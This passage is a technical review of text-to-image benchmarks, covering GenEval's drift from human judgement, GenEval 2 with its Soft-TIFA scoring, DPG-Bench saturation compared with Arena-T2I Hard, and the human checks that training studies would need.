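| Li and colleagues, coloured shapes | GenEval | New | Detector instead of a pixel program | New |
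| Ban and colleagues, questions and PickScore | Arena-T2I Hard | Harder, same website | Gemini-3-flash instead of Qwen3.5-27B | Same decomposer |
| Ban and colleagues, questions and PickScore | DPG-Bench | New | Gemini-3-flash instead of Qwen3.5-27B | Presumably the benchmark's own |

Four of these groups, led by Feng, Huang, Li and Ban, also asked people to compare images, but the results of such comparisons still depend on the choice of prompts. When Li and colleagues trained a generator on easy prompts about coloured shapes, people preferred its images to the original generator's in 93.3 per cent of comparisons on shape prompts. On prompts from GenEval, the figure was 62.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 50 to 75. A blind vote on familiar prompts can therefore be less informative about general ability than an automatic test on unfamiliar ones.

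### GenEval's drift from human judgement

GenEval's checker agreed with people fairly well in 2023, but it has stayed the same while generators have changed. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected 23,226 human judgements of images from eight generators. Three people answered separate questions about whether each image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that they would not confuse the two. All three gave the same label for 85.1 per cent of the images.

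The table compares GenEval's automatic score with the share of images that a majority of annotators accepted. "Rewritten" prompts have added detail, which many current systems insert before generating an image. The checker and the annotators still judged each image against the original prompt.

| Generator | Checker, original prompts | People, original prompts | Checker, rewritten | People, rewritten |
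|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| SD3-Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| SD3.5-Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel, with written reasoning | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

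The checker's scores were within about three points of human judgement for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It ranked Gemini below Bagel on the original prompts, while people ranked Gemini above Bagel. Kamath and colleagues attribute this benchmark drift to the detector and CLIP, which are no longer reliable on images from recent generators. Separately, the position check is likely to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

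GenEval underrates strong generators partly because they produce more correct images, which gives the checker more images to reject wrongly. This would widen the gap even if the checker's error rates stayed the same. With $f$ and $g$ both fixed at 0.10, the formula gives a checker score 1.5 points above the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 8.6 points below it for Gemini. That is about half of Gemini's actual gap, so the error rates probably got worse too.

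Another result suggests that GenEval's checker rejects some correct images. *EPIC* (2026), a method that steers a generator without training it, had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of its images that the checker had failed, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. This audit could only raise the score because it did not recheck the images that had passed. GPT-5.5 also makes mistakes.

*SANEval* (2026) compared automatic scores with people's ratings of 500 images on a five-point scale. The correlation was −0.03 for GenEval and −0.02 for T2I-CompBench++, so neither score predicted the ratings. *SANEval*'s own score correlated with them only at 0.22. A correlation can be low because most of the images deserve similar ratings, so this result is weaker evidence of drift than the direct comparison by Kamath and colleagues.

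### What a score of 0.95 means

The checker rejected at least 17.7 of every 100 Gemini images, while people accepted 93.1, so its rate of wrong rejections was at least 19 per cent. At that rate, even a perfect generator would score no more than 0.81. None of the eight generators scored above 0.872, although people accepted as many as 96.7 per cent of one generator's images.

A generator can therefore reach 0.95 only if its images suit the checker unusually well. Even if every image is correct, that score requires the checker to reject only 5 per cent of them. The same calculation gives wrong-rejection rates of at least 7 per cent for SD3-Medium and 10 per cent for SD3.5-Large on the original prompts. The study did not include Flow-GRPO's base model, SD3.5-M, but that model comes from the same family. Training on the checker has probably taught the model both to draw the right objects and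 to draw them in a way the detector recognises.

That makes the size of the real gain uncertain, though it need not be harmful, since well-separated objects are easier for people to recognise too. Suppose that when SD3.5-M scored 0.63 before training, the detector was wrongly rejecting 9 per cent of correct images and accepting no incorrect ones. People would then have accepted about 69 per cent of the images. After training they might accept nearly all of them, a gain about as large as the measured one. They might also accept far fewer than 95 per cent, if the generator has learned to produce incorrect images that the detector accepts. The gains on T2I-CompBench++ and on unseen objects suggest that the improvement is substantial, but only human labels for the trained generator's images could measure it.

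Comparisons with other systems are less reliable. Flow-GRPO's 11-point lead over GPT-4o is smaller than the checker's error on Gemini, so people might well rank GPT-4o higher. They might also reverse the rankings of trained models, which differ by even less.

Rewriting prompts is also a strong baseline. It raised the share of FLUX.1 dev's images that people accepted from 73.1 to 95.3 per cent without any training. A study that trains on short prompts and reports a large gain on GenEval should therefore also show how the untrained generator performs with rewritten prompts. Otherwise, training may be an expensive way to get a gain that a language model could have provided by rewriting the prompts.

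### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to be harder and less dependent on one detector. Its 800 templated prompts cover 40 kinds of object, half of them outside COCO, with 18 colours, materials and patterns, and counts from two to seven. They also include depth relations, such as "behind", and actions between animals or people, such as "chasing".

Each object, attribute, count or relation in a prompt is an atom. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms: the number, the colour, the two kinds of animal and the action. The benchmark has 100 prompts for each number of atoms from three to ten. Annotators labelled images for half of the prompts atom by atom, and an image counted as correct only if every atom was right.

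With rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image got 85.3 per cent of atoms right but only 35.8 per cent of whole prompts. If each atom succeeded independently with probability 0.853, the average chance of a perfect image across prompts of three to ten atoms would be 38 per cent. The accumulation of ordinary errors can therefore explain the low score for whole prompts, without a special weakness in combining requirements. Those errors were uneven, with Qwen-Image right about 99 per cent of the time on objects but only 60 per cent on relative position.

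GenEval 2's automatic score is Soft-TIFA. A program writes one question per atom from the template that produced the prompt, and Qwen3-VL-8B gives a probability to each correct answer. The plain mean of these probabilities (AM) estimates the share of atoms that are right, while their geometric mean (GM) is meant to track whether the whole image is right. If one picks a fully correct image and an incorrect one at random, GM scores the correct one higher 94.5 per cent of the time. With the same judge, VQAScore, which asks a single question, does so 92.4 per cent of the time, and TIFA 91.6 per cent. Part of this success may come from telling short prompts from long ones, since images for short prompts are much more often correct.

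GM is useful for ranking images, but it isn't the percentage of images that are correct. If an image has ten atoms, nine with probability 1 and one with 0.05, its GM is 0.74, even though a person would count the image as wrong. This helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a GM of 44.6 but a human score of 31.0. Its AM of 82.8 was closer to the corresponding human score of 84.4.

Splitting the prompt may also keep a test accurate for longer. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with three Qwen judges released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each judge's scores matched human judgments less well for generators released after that judge. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA, possibly because a question about one object is easier to answer when the kind of image is unfamiliar. They warn that Soft-TIFA may drift over a longer period, and they found that its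 scoring was already stricter than people's on actions. They also advise against using GPT-4o as a benchmark judge, because its owner can change or withdraw it, which would prevent later researchers from reproducing the scores.

GenEval 2 can become a circular test, as GenEval did. When Li and colleagues used it as a training reward, the generator's GenEval 2 score rose about three times as much as its GenEval score. Once a benchmark's checker has been used as the reward, the score on that benchmark needs support from another test.

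### Long prompts from real users

Question-based benchmarks have become outdated for a different reason, which is that strong generators now pass nearly all their questions. According to *FiRe* (2026), DPG-Bench's makers took captions and prompts from existing collections and had GPT-4 extend them to describe more objects, attributes and relations. The extended prompts average about 70 words. Ban and colleagues built Arena-T2I Hard from much longer prompts that real users had submitted. They inspected these by hand and chose 310 that were especially long and produced many questions. The chosen prompts average about 430 words and 31 questions.

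One prompt is for a full-body portrait of a young woman with two pupils in each eye, a tattoo with specified wording, a silver cross in one ear, and rings in her lip and nose. It has 74 questions. The best system in the study failed about 17 of them, including those about the pupils, the tattoo and the lip ring.

The table shows six of the 11 commercial systems, all scored by Gemini-3-flash. The last column is the system's rank in Arena's public vote.

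| System | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | Davidsonian Scene Graph | Vote rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 0.970 | 0.946 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.965 | 0.934 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 0.942 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 0.914 | 29 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 0.837 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 0.855 | 42 |

All 11 systems score between 0.89 and 0.97 on DPG-Bench, which leaves little room for improvement, and ten of them are within 0.023 of one another. In the accuracy test described earlier, the judge, Gemini-3-flash, wrongly rejected about 4 per cent of the requirements that images met. At that rate, a flawless generator would score about 0.96. The judge may make fewer errors on DPG-Bench's simpler prompts, but their effect on scores could easily exceed the differences between the leading systems.

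DPG-Bench still ranks the 11 systems in broadly the same order as Arena-T2I Hard, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The main effect of saturation is that its scores no longer show how far apart the systems are. Progress by weaker generators can also be hard to see on DPG-Bench. Training on questions and PickScore raised SD3.5-M's score there from 0.894 to 0.915, a seemingly negligible gain that removed a fifth of the recorded failures. On Arena-T2I Hard, the same training raised its score from 0.328 to 0.405, removing about a ninth of the failures. FLUX.1 dev rose from 0.902 to 0.935 on DPG-Bench and from 0.446 to 0.529 on Arena-T2I Hard.

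More faithful systems tend to be more popular, with a rank correlation of about 0.64 across 11 systems. The three most faithful are also the three most popular of the 11, and the least faithful is the least popular. But some systems rank very differently on the two measures. Recraft V4 ranks 29th in the public vote but fourth of 11 in faithfulness, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranks 15th in the vote and tenth in faithfulness. Ban and colleagues conclude that voters sometimes put looks ahead of details in the prompt. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls such votes the gold standard for overall comparison but notes that they can't show which abilities produce a ranking.

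The faithfulness scores also come from a VLM judge, which is a weakness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, Gemini-3-flash answered them, and a Gemini image model came first. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead, Grok Imagine moved ahead by 0.001, so first place is effectively a tie. Ban and colleagues do not report the ranking under a judge from another company. They measured the judge's accuracy on ordinary prompts and on images from SD3-Medium, so its accuracy is unknown when it must answer 74 questions about a portrait from a much stronger system.

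New tests will saturate as well. *FiRe* describes one, GenEval++, whose 280 prompts are more complex. A benchmark written by a program is easier to renew. After GPT-Image-2, a recent OpenAI system, passed 87 per cent of the coloured-shape tasks in VVRBench, Li and colleagues used their program to generate 720 harder ones. The best system on these, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, passed 21 per cent.

### Checks that a careful study would report

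The most useful addition would be the missing check described earlier, in which people answer the same questions as the judge about images generated before and after training. Annotators shouldn't know which generator made each image, and the results should list the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each type of question, such as counts, positions and written text.

This would not require a very large study. Suppose training raises the share of unmet requirements that the judge wrongly accepts from one in six to one in three, as in the earlier example, but for a single type of question. Comparing about 100 unmet requirements of that type from before training with 100 from after would detect the change four times out of five, if the answers are independent. If the generator meets 80 per cent of its requirements, finding 100 unmet ones would take about 500 answers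 per type at each stage.

Researchers should evaluate image quality with measures that were not used in training, preferably on prompts unlike the training prompts. They also need to check diversity separately, because scoring images one at a time doesn't show whether it has fallen. They can do this by generating several images per prompt and measuring how much they differ. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* also checks for unwanted patterns by having a second VLM answer four fixed questions about visual styles that the prompt did not request. Such a question can reveal that a generator has started adding the same sunset to unrelated scenes, even when every requested object is present.

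Test prompts from outside the training distribution should differ from the training prompts in more than wording. Useful changes include objects that never appeared in training, larger object counts, longer lists of requirements and requests from a different group of users. Reporting results separately for each change would show which changes the generator can handle. A generator might place unfamiliar objects correctly but fail to count beyond four, and a single average would hide this.
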